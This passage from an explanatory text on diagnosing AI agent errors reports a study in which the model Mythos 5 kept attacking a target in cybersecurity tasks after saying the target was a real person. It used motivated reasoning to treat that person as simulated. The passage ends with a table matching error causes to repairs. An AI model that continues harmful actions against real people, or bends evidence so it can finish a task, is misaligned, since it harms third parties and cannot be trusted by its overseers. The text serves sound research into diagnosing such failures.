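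In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of the run that the model would have continued from. The additions indicated or stated that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, or asked it directly about the target.

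After about four factual additions on average, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With another section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence against simple confusion, though not conclusive. A direct question makes the model consider who the target is, which it may never do in the middle of a long task. In many of the attacking runs, the trace contained no reasoning about real-world harm. The result also depended on the question's wording. Six of the seven models compared often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between their answers and their actions was clear in just three.

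Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it interpreted the evidence to favor the conclusion that would let it continue the task. For example, it treated instructions for an AI coding assistant in the target's files as a sign that the target was itself an AI, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same instructions. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the target was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

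The researchers suspect that training favoured completing the task, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect. They also relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers. They tested only cybersecurity tasks, so the finding may not apply to an agent writing an accident report.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If the institute had assumed that Mythos 5 was confused, it might have added more facts about the target to the prompt, and the replays show that this wouldn't have worked. An ordinary hallucination can waste a repair in the same way:

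| Likely cause | Repair that fits | Repair that probably won't help |
|---|---|---|
| The information isn't available | Supply it, or let the agent ask or report the gap | Checking the report against the agent's own notes |
| The model knows a fact but recalls it wrongly | Have the agent look it up or recall it as a separate question | Training the model on the same fact again |
| The agent misreads a detail it was given | Have it quote the detail just before using it | Adding web search |
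| It claims a cause without testing it | Require a comparison, such as Northgate with Southgate | Asking for a longer explanation |
| It loses the goal during the run | Remind it of the specific next actions | Supplying more facts about the subject |
| Training rewards complete answers over honest ones | Reward admissions during training | Repeating the goal |

These repairs are starting points, and some help with several causes. Having the agent quote its source would catch both the invented rate and the one from Southgate's file, because the agent would find no line in Northgate's files to quote for either. Yu and colleagues argue that locating an error more precisely is worthwhile only when it changes what someone can repair. If the agent can easily redo the whole calculation, nobody needs to know which of its four remainders was wrong first.

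Expensive repairs justify more diagnosis beforehand. A company could spend weeks training an agent to admit gaps when the agent had in fact been reading Southgate's file. The company could have found this out with little work by running twenty continuations with Southgate's rate changed to 5.6. If the tests point to training, the safety manager at Northgate probably can't retrain the model, but can still check each figure against the files and tell the agent that an incomplete report is acceptable.
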